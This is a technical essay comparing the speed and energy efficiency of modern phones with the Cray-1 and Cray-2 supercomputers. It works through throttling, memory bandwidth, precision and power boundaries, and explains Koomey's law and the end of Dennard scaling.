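A phone has no fan, so its heat has to leave through the case, which must stay cool enough to hold. According to Notebookcheck, the A18 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 16 Pro, draws up to about 10 watts under high load and averages around 4 watts in sustained use. In one of its graphics tests, with the screen on, the site measured 11.3 to 12.6 watts. BGR's comparison with a 1980s supercomputer uses 40 watts, but that is the rate at which an iPhone 17 charges, several times what the chip can use for long.

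When a phone's chip gets too hot, the phone lowers the chip's clock speed. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured the effect by having phones write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses, in a room at about 22°C. The phones ran Qwen 2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The iPhone 16 Pro began at about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, slowed sharply by the third essay and settled at 23.7, a loss of 41%. The Galaxy S24 Ultra peaked at 12.2 and settled at about 10.4, a loss of 15%, with a low of 9.6 on the last essay.

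The Galaxy's milder decline is partly due to the test set-up. The researchers kept its screen off and processed the prompt in small pieces to avoid overheating, because with less careful settings the phone had cut its GPU clock to a minimum. They tested only one phone of each model, with different software on each, so the gap between the two brands is weak evidence of how the chips compare.

Measuring a phone's power is harder than measuring its speed. A laboratory meter gives the most accurate readings, but researchers have to open the phone and bypass its battery, which changes how it sheds heat. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues instead read the battery's voltage and current on a Galaxy S25 Ultra ten times a second and multiplied the two to get power. They controlled the phone over Wi-Fi, because a USB cable would have charged it, and subtracted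 the power it used when idle.

Tummalapalli and colleagues took similar battery readings on the Galaxy S24 Ultra, without subtracting idle power. The phone drew 1.9 watts at first and 1.2 by the end, averaging 1.6. Apple's software does not let apps read power, so for the iPhone they could record only the battery's drop from 100% to 95%.

The drop in battery level gives a rough estimate of power use. The iPhone 16 Pro's battery holds about 14 watt-hours, and 5% of that is 2,500 joules. The 20 essays took about 11 minutes, so the phone averaged 3.7 watts, including whatever the screen used. This is close to Notebookcheck's 4 watts. The Galaxy's 19-watt-hour battery lost 7% in 51 minutes, which works out to 1.6 watts and matches the battery readings. The iPhone estimate could be off by a third or more because the battery level changes in coarse steps.

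Apple has since put a vapor chamber into its Pro phones. Liquid in this flat, sealed container evaporates near the chip and condenses farther away, which spreads the heat. Apple claimed up to 40% better sustained performance for the iPhone 17 Pro than for its predecessor. In a graphics stress test reported by Notebookcheck, the iPhone 17 Pro Max's slowest run was faster than the iPhone 16 Pro Max's fastest, but both phones lost a similar share of their speed as they warmed up.

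The iPhone 18 Pro's vapor chamber has three times the surface area. Apple also moved the memory from on top of the processor to beside it, so the processor touches the chamber. The company claims another gain of up to 40%. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Benchmarks Reveal Speed of A20 Pro* (2026), the first benchmark scores don't show how the phone performs under long, demanding loads.

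### Memory bandwidth

Even a cool phone often runs far below its peak speed because its arithmetic units are waiting for data. Longbottom tested the 2021 phone on a 41-megabyte list, which is too large for the fast memory on the chip. All eight cores together reached 34 GFLOP/s when the program did 32 operations on each number, but only 2.4 GFLOP/s when it did two. In both cases, the phone processed slightly more than a billion numbers per second, about as fast as its memory could supply them. With a 0.4-megabyte list, the two-operation version ran at 16 GFLOP/s.

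Faster arithmetic makes this problem worse. Zakharko calculated that each of the A19's GPU cores would need about 93 billion bytes per second (GB/s) to keep its matrix unit busy if every matrix came from main memory, or about 467 GB/s for all five cores. A hardware database, *Apple 5-Core A19 Full Specs*, lists 68.3 GB/s for the whole chip, about 15% of that. On the M1's neural engine, Bryngelson found that a program has to do about 141 FLOP per byte it fetches, or 282 per FP16 number, to keep the arithmetic units busy. Bryngelson also found that programs slowed down once their working data exceeded 2 megabytes.

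Language models meet this requirement when they process the prompt but not when they generate the answer. As Ehsani and colleagues explain, a phone can process all the tokens of a prompt together by multiplying large matrices, which reuses every parameter many times. It generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the processor has to fetch all the parameters from memory and use each of them only once.

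The iPhone 16 Pro's results fit this. Qwen 2.5 has 1.5 billion parameters of 4 bits each, so generating a token requires reading about 0.75 GB and performing about 3 billion FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At 40 tokens per second, the phone read about 30 GB/s and computed at about 120 GFLOP/s. The A18 Pro's six GPU cores peak at about 2.2 TFLOP/s in FP32 if they run at roughly the A19's clock speed, so the phone used about 5% of that peak when cool and 3% when hot.

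The A20 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro. Notebookcheck attributes this to a memory connection that is reportedly 96 bits wide instead of 64. If bandwidth is the bottleneck, text generation should speed up by about 50% too, no matter how much faster the arithmetic becomes.

Slow memory also raises the energy per operation. Once warm, the Galaxy S24 Ultra generated 10.4 tokens per second, or about 31 GFLOP/s, on about 1.5 watts. That is about 48 picojoules per FLOP, at least ten times the M-series GPU figures, even though Qwen's arithmetic on the Galaxy used FP16 and the M-series GPUs multiplied large matrices in FP32. The phone draws about 0.8 watts when idle, according to Tummalapalli and colleagues. Subtracting idle power, as Ehsani and colleagues do, would lower the Galaxy's figure to about 22 picojoules, still roughly five to ten times the M-series figures.

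## Is the comparison between the Cray-1 and a phone fair?

The iPhone 17's GPU has a calculated peak of 2,073.6 GFLOP/s in FP32, which is 12,960 times the Cray-1's 160 MFLOP/s. Its clock is about 20 times faster (1.62 GHz against 80 MHz), and its greater parallelism lets it complete 640 times as many FLOP per cycle (1,280 against 2). Zakharko's measured speed of 1,880 GFLOP/s would give a ratio of 11,750.

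The phone's power is an assumption. Notebookcheck reports about 10 watts for the iPhone 16 Pro's chip under high load, and the iPhone 17's should be similar. The Cray-1 drew 115,000 watts, 11,500 times as much. Efficiency is speed divided by power, so the two ratios multiply:

12,960 × 11,500 ≈ 149 million

At these rates, the phone would perform a trillion FLOP in half a second, using about 5 joules. The Cray-1 took an hour and 44 minutes and used 200 kilowatt-hours.

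The iPhone 17 came out in 2025, 49 years after the first Cray-1. Speed rose by a factor of 12,960, or 13.7 doublings, and efficiency by a factor of 149 million, or 27.2 doublings. On average, speed doubled every 3.6 years and efficiency every 1.8 years. About half of the efficiency doublings came from higher speed and half from lower power. The 1.8 years are close to the 1.57 years that *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found for computers built between 1946 and 2009.

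### The same comparison under other rules

The table shows the same calculation for other processors, number formats and tests. Every row uses 115 kilowatts for the Cray-1. The phone speeds come from several devices, and two rows use Apple's M1 generation of computer chips because nobody has measured the same units inside a phone as carefully.

| Phone or chip | Phone speed | Cray-1 speed | Speed ratio | Assumed phone power | Power ratio | Efficiency ratio |
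|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural engine, FP16 (M1 generation) | 12,000 GFLOP/s | 160 MFLOP/s (peak) | 75,000 | 6 W | 19,000 | 1.4 billion |
| GPU peak, FP32 (iPhone 17) | 2,074 GFLOP/s | 160 MFLOP/s (peak) | 13,000 | 10 W | 11,500 | 150 million |
| Language model, warm (iPhone 16 Pro) | 71 GFLOP/s | 11.9 MFLOP/s (Livermore average) | 6,000 | 3.7 W | 31,000 | 190 million |
| CPU matrix unit, FP64, estimated (M1) | 225 GFLOP/s | 160 MFLOP/s (peak) | 1,400 | 4.5 W | 26,000 | 36 million |
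| Eight CPU cores, FP32 (2021 phone) | 35.7 GFLOP/s | 122 MFLOP/s (Longbottom's maximum) | 293 | 4 W | 29,000 | 8.4 million |
| One core, Livermore average, FP64 (2021 phone) | 1.47 GFLOP/s | 11.9 MFLOP/s | 123 | 2 W | 57,500 | 7.1 million |
| One core, Linpack with 100 unknowns, FP64 (2021 phone) | 1.99 GFLOP/s | 27 MFLOP/s | 74 | 2 W | 57,500 | 4.2 million |

The 6 watts for the neural engine are Bryngelson's 0.5 picojoules per FLOP times 12 trillion FLOP per second. The 3.7 watts are estimated from the iPhone 16 Pro's battery drain. The 4.5 watts for the matrix unit are the M1's FP32 speed of 0.90 TFLOP/s divided by 200 GFLOP/s per watt. The FP64 speed is based on the assumption that the unit runs a quarter as fast on numbers twice as long. The 4 watts for eight cores are Notebookcheck's sustained average for a different chip.

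The figure of 2 watts for a single core is a guess. If the core drew 1 watt, the efficiency ratio on Linpack would double to 8.5 million, and if it drew 4 watts, the ratio would halve to 2.1 million.

The speed ratio therefore ranges from 74 to 75,000, and the efficiency ratio from about 4 million to over a billion. The doubling times vary far less because they depend on the logarithm of the ratio. With the neural engine as the end point, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years and speed every 2.8 years. With one core running Linpack as the end point, efficiency doubled every 2.0 years and speed every 7.3 years.

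The ratio can vary widely even within one benchmark. Across the 24 Livermore Loops, the lowest speed of Longbottom's 2021 phone was 428 times the Cray-1's lowest, but its highest speed was only 20 times the Cray-1's highest. The two machines may have reached these speeds on different loops. Most of the variation comes from the Cray-1, whose speed depended heavily on how well a loop used its vector hardware.

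Using one core also leaves most of the phone idle. On the Whetstone benchmark, a mix of simple calculations from the 1970s, one core was about 150 times as fast as the Cray-1. All eight cores together were 757 times as fast as the Cray-1, but only about five times as fast as the one core, because six of them are slow, low-power cores.

### Precision

The Cray-1 computed with 64-bit numbers, while the phone's GPU uses 32-bit numbers and its neural engine uses 16-bit ones. Multiplying two of the Cray-1's 48-bit significands takes 2,304 bit multiplications, against 576 in FP32 and 121 in FP16. Counting bit multiplications instead of FLOP would reduce the GPU's efficiency ratio by a factor of 4, to about 37 million, and the neural engine's by a factor of 19, to about 75 million. The GPU figure happens to be close to the 36 million estimated for the matrix unit in FP64. These corrections are probably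 too large, because the rest of an arithmetic unit grows more slowly with the width of the numbers than the multiplier does.

A program can work around the GPU's lack of FP64 hardware by representing each number as the sum of two FP32 numbers. This gives a 48-bit significand, as wide as the Cray-1's, but a much smaller range of exponents. Each addition or multiplication takes about ten ordinary instructions. The iPhone 17's GPU can issue about a trillion instructions per second, so it would reach perhaps 100 GFLOP/s, or about 600 times the Cray-1's peak. At 10 watts, it would be about 7 million times as energy-efficient as the Cray-1.

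For a weather or fluid simulation that needs 14 digits, the GPU's ratio of 13,000 is too high by a factor of about 20. The ratio is fair for a job that needs only seven digits, such as drawing graphics. The Cray-1 had no faster mode for short numbers, so its users gained no speed when they needed fewer than 64 bits.

### Peak speeds and benchmarks

Much larger errors come from dividing one machine's peak by the other's benchmark score. The iPhone 17's GPU peak divided by the Cray-1's Linpack score of 27 MFLOP/s gives 77,000. With the Cray-1's early score of 3.4 MFLOP/s, the ratio becomes 610,000. The reverse mismatch, one phone core's Linpack score divided by the Cray-1's peak, gives 12.

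Comparing peak with peak gives a fairly similar speed ratio to comparing benchmark with benchmark, at least for CPU cores. One core of Longbottom's phone has an FP64 peak of 16 GFLOP/s, 100 times the Cray-1's. The ratio is 74 on Linpack and 123 on the Livermore average, fairly close to 100 because both machines reached a similarly small share of their peaks.

Nobody seems to have run the Livermore Loops or the 100-unknown Linpack on a phone's GPU, so the language model is a rough substitute. It used 3% to 5% of the iPhone 16 Pro's GPU peak, while the Cray-1 averaged 7.4% of its peak on the Livermore Loops. At those speeds, the phone is 6,000 to 10,000 times as fast. The programs are unrelated, so this shows only that the figure of 13,000 does not depend on the Cray-1 running unusually far below its peak or the phone running unusually close to its own.

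### Bursts and continuous running

A Cray-1 could run at full load for as long as its cooling worked, but a phone slows down within minutes. If the iPhone 17's GPU lost 41% of its speed, as the iPhone 16 Pro did when generating text, it would settle at about 1,220 GFLOP/s, which is 7,600 times the Cray-1's peak.

Heat hurts the speed ratio more than the efficiency ratio. A chip that slows down also lowers its voltage, so it uses less energy per operation. If the phone drew 4 watts at the lower speed, its efficiency would be about 220 million times the Cray-1's, higher than during the burst. The 41% comes from another phone running a program limited by memory, so both numbers are rough.

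A phone also runs out of battery. At 4 watts, a 14 watt-hour battery would last three and a half hours. In that time, the GPU would do as much arithmetic as a Cray-1 running at its peak for three years.

### Chip power and whole-machine power

The 10 watts cover the phone's chip, while the Cray-1's 115 kilowatts include its memory and the power conversion inside the cabinet. A stricter comparison would add the phone's screen and charger, and the compressors of the Cray-1's cooling system. The iPhone 16 Pro drew up to about 12 watts in Notebookcheck's graphics test with the screen on, and charging losses might raise that to 15 watts at the wall socket. With the compressors, the Cray-1 would draw an estimated 153 kilowatts. The power ratio would then be 10,200 and the efficiency ratio 132 million, slightly below the original 149 million.

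Deliberately mismatching the boundaries has a larger effect. Comparing the power of the Cray-1's circuit modules alone (81 kilowatts) with the phone's power at the wall socket gives an efficiency ratio of 70 million. Comparing the Cray-1 with its cooling to the phone's bare chip gives 198 million, less than three times as high.

The comparison should leave out the power a phone's screen draws, since the Cray-1 had no screen. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009) applies the same principle in its data on older computers. It subtracts 5 watts from each laptop's draw for the screen, because its figures for desktop computers exclude the monitor.

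Koomey and colleagues also warn against estimating a computer's power use from the rating printed on its power supply, which is usually two to three times what the machine draws in use. Longbottom describes the Cray-1's 115 kilowatts as its power supply, which sounds like such a rating, but the circuit modules alone account for 81 kilowatts, so the actual draw cannot be far below 115.

### Memory

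The Cray-1's memory delivered one 64-bit word per cycle, or 640 million bytes per second. At peak speed, that was 4 bytes for every FLOP. The iPhone 17's memory delivers 68.3 billion bytes per second, 107 times as much, but its GPU is 13,000 times as fast as the Cray-1. The GPU gets one byte for every 30 FLOP, about 1/120 of what the Cray-1 had.

Memory limited the Cray-1 to about 53 MFLOP/s on y + t·x, the main loop of the old Linpack test. In FP32, the loop moves 12 bytes for every two FLOP, so the iPhone 17 could run it at no more than 11.4 GFLOP/s when the vectors are too long for its on-chip memory. That is 214 times the Cray-1's limit. In FP64 the ratio falls to 107, and if the phone draws 10 watts, the efficiency ratio falls to 1.2 million, lower than in any row of the table.

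A commenter on Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, who said they had worked for Cray similarly argued that some programs might still run faster on a Cray-2, Cray's 1985 machine, than on a phone's processor. They said the Cray-2's memory had 128 banks, each with a cycle time of 160 nanoseconds. If a program spread its requests evenly over the banks, the memory could serve 128 requests every 160 nanoseconds, or 800 million per second.

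Phones fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. A program that needs one number from each of many scattered blocks gets at most about 0.5 to 1.1 billion numbers per second from the iPhone 17's memory. For such programs the two machines could be roughly equal, so the commenter's guess is plausible. When the data lie next to each other, the phone is much faster. Its bandwidth is more than eight times the 64 billion bits (8 billion bytes) per second that the commenter gave for the Cray-2.

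Memory bandwidth would limit few of the Cray-1's own programs on a phone. The largest Cray-1 had 8.4 megabytes of memory, and phone chips have several megabytes of on-chip memory, which is much faster to access than main memory. Bandwidth matters more for modern programs, which are written to process gigabytes of data.

### A supercomputer against a consumer product

The Cray-1 cost $7 million to $9 million, and an iPhone 17 costs $799. Critics could argue that the comparison mixes 50 years of progress with a difference in purpose, because Cray's engineers pursued speed regardless of electricity use, while phone designers work within a few watts. A cheap computer from the Cray-1's time offers one way to check this.

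The MITS Altair 8800, launched in 1975, was a hobbyist kit with an 8-bit Intel microprocessor. For the 2011 paper, Koomey measured the power use of a collector's Altair. On the resulting graph of computations per kilowatt-hour, the Altair "sits right near the Cray-1", according to Slashdot's *Whither Moore's Law; Introducing Koomey's Law*.

Two other home computers were less efficient than the Cray-1. Koomey and colleagues list the Cray-1 at 2.69 billion computations per kilowatt-hour, the Commodore 64 of 1982 at 2.12 billion and the Apple IIe of 1983 at 2.06 billion. The IBM PC of 1981 was more efficient, at 12.6 billion, almost five times the Cray-1's figure.

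The Altair's power can be estimated from its speed. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) gives the Altair a performance index of 0.01. Koomey and colleagues use 86 for the Cray-1 on a closely related scale, which makes the Cray-1 about 8,600 times as fast. If the Altair had the same efficiency as the Cray-1, it would draw 13 watts, which is plausible for a small box with one microprocessor.

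Computing power also cost about the same on the Altair and the Cray-1. Nordhaus lists the Altair at $500 and the Cray-1 at $10 million, with a performance index of 150 for the Cray-1. In 1996 dollars, one unit of performance cost about $137,000 on the Altair and $157,000 on the Cray-1.

These "computations" are not FLOP, because Nordhaus's index for machines of this period combines the speed of addition and multiplication with word length and memory size. The Altair had no floating-point hardware and took on the order of a millisecond to do a floating-point operation in software. At 13 watts, that is roughly 75 FLOP per joule, in a shorter number format than the Cray-1's. The Cray-1 achieved about 100 FLOP per joule on the Livermore average and 1,390 at peak. The Altair was therefore roughly as efficient as the Cray-1 on ordinary code, but the Cray-1 was nearly 20 times as efficient when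 code kept its vector units full.

Starting from the Altair, a 1975 hobbyist's computer, would give an efficiency gain similar to or larger than the hundred-million-fold gain from the Cray-1, so that gain does not come from picking an especially wasteful machine. The speed ratio, however, does depend on the starting point. The Altair and the iPhone drew about the same power, so almost all of the efficiency gain between them went into speed, and the phone is on the order of a hundred million times as fast. The speed ratio from the Cray-1 is much smaller because it was the fastest computer of its day. By price, the Cray-1's modern counterpart is a supercomputer.

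The same problem affects estimates of what a phone would once have cost. Fortune (2016) reported a calculation by the marketing firm WebpageFX that a smartphone's functions would have cost $32.1 million in 1985. Nearly all of that was $32 million for a Cray-2, and the rest included a $3,700 camcorder and a $400 portable CD player. Nordhaus lists the Cray-2 at $10 million. By the same index, a buyer could have matched its performance with about 3,200 PC clones at $2,000 each, for $6.3 million, though nobody could have made them work together on one problem.

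### Popular versions of the comparison

Most popular articles compare phones with the Cray-2 instead of the Cray-1. The Cray-2's 1.9 GFLOP/s is a peak speed, since four processors each completing two FLOP per cycle at 244 million cycles per second give 1.95 GFLOP/s. That is 12 times the Cray-1's peak, so the phone's advantage is 12 times smaller.

Adobe's *Fast-forward*, published in 2022, says the iPhone 12 runs at 11 teraflops, "or 11 trillion operations per second", about 5,000 times the speed of a Cray-2. It says a Cray-2 scaled up to match would weigh 27.5 million pounds and cover 80,000 square feet, which is 5,000 times one Cray-2's 5,500 pounds and 16 square feet. Dividing 11 trillion by the Cray-2's 1.9 billion operations per second gives about 5,800 rather than 5,000.

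The 11 trillion operations per second is Apple's rating for the iPhone 12's neural engine, and Apple did not define an "operation". The figure cannot describe the phone's GPU, because the M1's GPU, from the same year and with twice as many cores, peaks at 2.6 TFLOP/s in FP32. The rating most likely counts FP16 multiplications and additions separately, rather than the 8-bit integer operations that such ratings often count. Apple gave the M1 family's neural engine the same rating, and Bryngelson measured about 12 TFLOP/s in FP16 on one of those chips.

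Adobe thus compared 16-bit arithmetic on a specialized unit with 64-bit arithmetic on a general-purpose supercomputer. The iPhone 12's GPU probably peaks at about 1 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 500 times the Cray-2's peak.

BGR updated Adobe's comparison for the iPhone 17 and used the GPU instead, which gives a ratio of 1,091. A reader of both articles would conclude that a phone five years newer is five times slower. BGR does not give the precision of its figure. LoveMyTool's *Your Smartphone vs. a 1985 Supercomputer* (2026) states that its figure of 2,000 GFLOP/s for the iPhone 16 Pro is in FP32, but doesn't mention that the Cray-2 used 64 bits.

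BGR also compares the 150 to 200 kilowatts the Cray-2 used with the 40 watts at which the iPhone charges, which makes the phone 4 to 5 million times as efficient. If the chip uses 10 watts, the phone is 16 to 22 million times as efficient, so using the charging power understates the gain by a factor of four.

In a post about BGR's article, Hackaday misread the units and said the phone had "slightly more" than the Cray-2's 1.9 GFLOP/s, a thousandfold error that readers soon corrected. Hackaday also suggested that the Cray-2 might be faster at vector work because the phone's processor is more general-purpose, but it overlooked the phone's GPU, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, much like a vector machine.

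One commenter did not believe the phone's 2 TFLOP/s because a GeForce RTX 5070 Ti, a powerful desktop graphics card, "does about 800Gflops". That card peaks at about 44 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 1/64 of that, about 0.7 TFLOP/s, in FP64. The commenter almost certainly compared the card's FP64 speed with the phone's FP32 speed. Another reader objected to the 40 watts and guessed about 10 watts in bursts and 4 sustained, which agrees with Notebookcheck.

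A curator at the Computer History Museum told the broadcaster KQED that the Cray-1 was "roughly equivalent to a first generation iPhone". That phone had the same processor design as the first Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, but ran at 412 MHz instead of 700. Longbottom measured the Pi at 42 MFLOP/s on Linpack and 55 on the Livermore Loops average. Scaling these results by clock speed suggests that the iPhone would reach about 25 on Linpack and 32 on the Livermore Loops, compared with 27 and 11.9 for the Cray-1. The curator's comparison is about right for Linpack but overstates the Cray-1's speed on the Livermore Loops.

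### Rules for a fair comparison

- Give the number format for both machines. If the formats differ, add a second ratio in the longer format, even if it has to be an estimate.
- Divide a peak by a peak, or a benchmark score by a score on the same benchmark with the same problem size. Old scores also need a date, because compilers improved.
- Take power from the run that produced the speed. If that is impossible, print the assumed watts beside the result so that readers can substitute their own. Charger and power-supply ratings don't count as measurements.
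- Draw the power boundary in the same place on both sides. In practice, this means including memory and either including or excluding both the phone's screen and charger and the Cray-1's cooling.
- For a phone, say whether the speed lasts for seconds or for an hour.
- Report the ratio of memory bandwidths too if the program works on more data than fits on the chip.
- Choose the machines to suit the question. Efficiency can be compared across classes of computer if someone has checked a cheap machine from the earlier period, as Koomey did with the Altair. For speed or price, compare machines that cost about the same, after inflation.
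- Convert the ratio to a doubling time before comparing it with any other pair of machines.

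## Ordinary processors and Koomey's law

Energy efficiency rose fairly steadily between the Cray-1 and the iPhone 17, and the rise had begun long before. Koomey and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.57 years for machines from ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer that the US War Department announced in 1946, to the laptops of 2009. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) helped popularize the trend as "Koomey's law", a name that Koomey's paper does not use.

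### How Koomey and colleagues counted

For each computer, Koomey and his colleagues divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. The 2009 version of the study covers 76 machines, from vacuum-tube mainframes to PCs and servers.

| Computer | Year | Computations per second | Power | Energy per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (tubes) | 1946 | 18 | 150,000 W | 8,200 J |
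| IBM 704 (tubes) | 1956 | 6,350 | 75,000 W | 12 J |
| IBM 7090 (transistors) | 1959 | 66,500 | 28,000 W | 0.42 J |
| PDP-11/20 | 1971 | 57,400 | 400 W | 7 millijoules |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 86 million | 115,000 W | 1.3 millijoules |
| IBM PC | 1981 | 250,000 | 72 W | 0.29 millijoules |
| MacBook | 2008 | 13.3 billion | 28 W | 2.1 nanojoules |

Most of the speeds come from Nordhaus's performance index. For a machine that Nordhaus had not rated, Koomey and colleagues multiplied his rating of a similar Dell computer by the ratio of the two machines' benchmark scores or theoretical speeds. For the six machines that allowed a check on this method, using theoretical speeds instead of benchmarks changed the ratings by between −8% and +20%, which is negligible compared with a trillionfold trend.

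Koomey's team included only computers whose power use somebody had measured. The early figures come from military surveys of the 1950s and 1960s. Koomey measured some PCs himself, loading the newer ones by opening 15 browser windows in quick succession. For some older PCs, the team used the highest power draw during start-up. Neither method necessarily runs a processor at full load, so the PCs may look a little more efficient than they were.

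The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the natural logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour over time. The line rises by 0.44 a year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.44, or 1.57 years. Individual machines typically lie a factor of three or four above or below the line. The Cray-1 was about three times as efficient as the fitted value for 1976.

The doubling time of 1.55 years for 1963 to 1981 is based on only five machines, so it could easily be off. The ten machines from 1946 to 1958 give 1.35 years, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.9 to 2.4 years. The gain from replacing tubes with transistors is much clearer. IBM's transistorized 7090 was about ten times as fast as the tube-based 704 of three years earlier and used little more than a third of the power, which made it 28 times as efficient.

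### Computations and FLOP

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) and many other texts restate Koomey's law in FLOP per joule, although Nordhaus's index does not count FLOP. The table lists ENIAC at 18 computations a second, whereas MIT Technology Review lists it at a few hundred calculations.

Counting instructions would be a worse way to compare efficiency. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, executed 60,000 instructions per second on 0.5 watts, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. That is 120,000 instructions per joule, 160 times the Cray-1's 750 computations per joule, but the 4004 worked on 4-bit numbers and had no floating-point hardware.

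The choice between computations and FLOP as the unit matters less over long periods. The MacBook did about 640,000 times as many computations per joule as the Cray-1. Its two processor cores could each finish four FP64 operations per cycle at 2.4 GHz, for a peak of 19.2 GFLOP/s. At 28 watts, that is 690 million FLOP per joule, about 490,000 times the Cray-1's peak of 1,390. Efficiency doubled every 1.7 years by either measure.

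The index doesn't count arithmetic done by graphics processors. For three PCs with powerful graphics cards, Koomey and colleagues included the cards' electricity use but none of their arithmetic. This was reasonable in 2009, when few programs used a GPU for anything other than graphics, but it would make no sense for a modern phone.

### Switching energy

Modern processors represent a 1 by holding a wire at the supply voltage V and a 0 by holding it at zero. The wire and the transistors attached to it act as a small capacitor with capacitance C. Raising the wire to V takes a charge of CV. The power supply delivers that charge at voltage V, so it supplies CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored in the capacitor and the other half becomes heat. When the wire returns to zero, the stored half becomes heat too. One full cycle therefore uses CV² of energy, according to lecture slides from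 the University of Notre Dame.

The energy of a floating-point operation is roughly CV² times the number of wires that charge and discharge, where C is the capacitance of each wire and V is the supply voltage. Shorter number formats use fewer wires, and smaller transistors have a lower C. Lowering the voltage helps most because energy depends on its square, so a 30% cut in voltage reduces the energy by about half.

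### Dennard scaling

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. In a MOSFET, still the basic type of transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through the silicon underneath. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. Dennard's group divided the voltage and every length, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor k, which leaves the electric field inside the transistor unchanged.

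Capacitance C is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The voltage V also falls by k, so the energy CV² falls by k³. The time to switch a transistor is the charge CV divided by the current. The charge falls by k² and the current by k, so each transistor switches k times as fast.

| Quantity | Factor | With k = 1.4 |
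|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltage, current, capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching time | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Area per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

In a made-up example, a chip has 100 million transistors and runs at 1 GHz, and a tenth of the transistors go through a full switching cycle in every clock cycle. Each transistor and its wiring have a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), and the supply voltage is 2.5 volts. Each switching cycle then uses 6.25 femtojoules, and the chip draws 62.5 watts.

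Shrinking everything by k = 1.4 reduces the capacitance to 0.71 femtofarads and the voltage to 1.79 volts, so each switch uses 2.28 femtojoules. The same area holds 196 million transistors, and the clock can run at 1.4 GHz. The chip does 1.96 × 1.4 = 2.74 times as much switching but still draws 62.5 watts, so the cooling system need not change.

The IBM group tested the idea with k = 5, scaling down a transistor with a 5-micrometer channel to one with a 1-micrometer channel. When the researchers divided the larger device's voltages and currents by five, the two devices' current-voltage curves nearly matched.

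The typical scaling factor between chip generations was 1.4. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* puts the gain in switches per unit of energy at a factor of 2.8 every two or three years. That corresponds to a doubling every 1.3 to 2 years, which is consistent with Koomey's 1.57 years. Performance only doubled per generation, because doubling the logic transistors raised instructions per cycle by a factor of about 1.4.

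The industry did not follow Dennard's rules very closely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through four chip generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so that new chips would work with existing systems. Power stayed manageable because manufacturers switched to CMOS, a circuit design in which current flows mainly while a wire's voltage is changing. A CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar chip of the older design.

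According to the same paper, voltage fell roughly in line with transistor size from the 0.5-micrometer generation to the 0.13-micrometer one. That would have cut the energy per switch by a factor of (0.5/0.13)³, or 57. Horowitz (2014) describes a slower decline in the 1990s, with voltage falling as the square root of transistor size, which would give a factor of 15. Clock speeds doubled with each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4, because designers split instructions into shorter steps. Power per unit of area rose thirtyfold in about two decades.

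### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, is lowered. In an example by Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by 160 millivolts makes the leakage a hundred times larger.

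Dennard and colleagues had already pointed out in 1974 that this leakage does not scale. Lowering the chip's absolute temperature by the same factor k would in principle fix it, but a chip shrunk fivefold would have to run at about −210°C, and the cold would alter the transistors' other properties.

While thresholds were high, leakage was negligible, and manufacturers could lower the threshold along with the supply voltage. By the 90-nanometer generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of the power of fast chips, according to Dennard (2006). This was partly a deliberate choice, because lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold fixed would have made the transistors switch much more slowly. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that the most efficient compromise is for leakage power to be about 30% of switching power.

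The gate insulator was another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that the insulator leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007, manufacturers redesigned it using materials such as hafnium oxide, which can be made thicker and still have the same effect on the transistor.

Authors give dates from 2000 to 2007 for the end of Dennard scaling, largely because they look at different symptoms. In the fastest processors, voltages began to level off at the 180-nanometer generation, around 2000. Clock speeds kept rising for a few years, which made chips hotter, and then stalled.

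Smaller transistors still saved energy, but less than before. If the voltage stays fixed and k is 1.4, energy per switch falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.74. The chip in the earlier example would draw 87 watts at its old clock speed of 1 GHz and 122 watts at 1.4 GHz. Energy per switch actually fell by about a factor of two per generation, according to Gustavus Adolphus College, which suggests that voltages were still falling slowly. Twice as many transistors at half the energy per switch use the same power at the same clock speed, so the clock speed had to stay the same.

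### Parallel cores

Designers could not raise the clock speed, so they used the additional transistors to put more processor cores on each chip. They had to do this because of power limits, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

Several slow cores can do the same work as one fast core on less power, because a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Suppose one core needs 1.2 volts to run at 3 GHz but only 0.9 volts at 1.5 GHz. Two cores at 1.5 GHz complete as many operations per second as one at 3 GHz. Each operation uses (0.9/1.2)², or 56%, of the switching energy, so the pair uses 44% less switching power.

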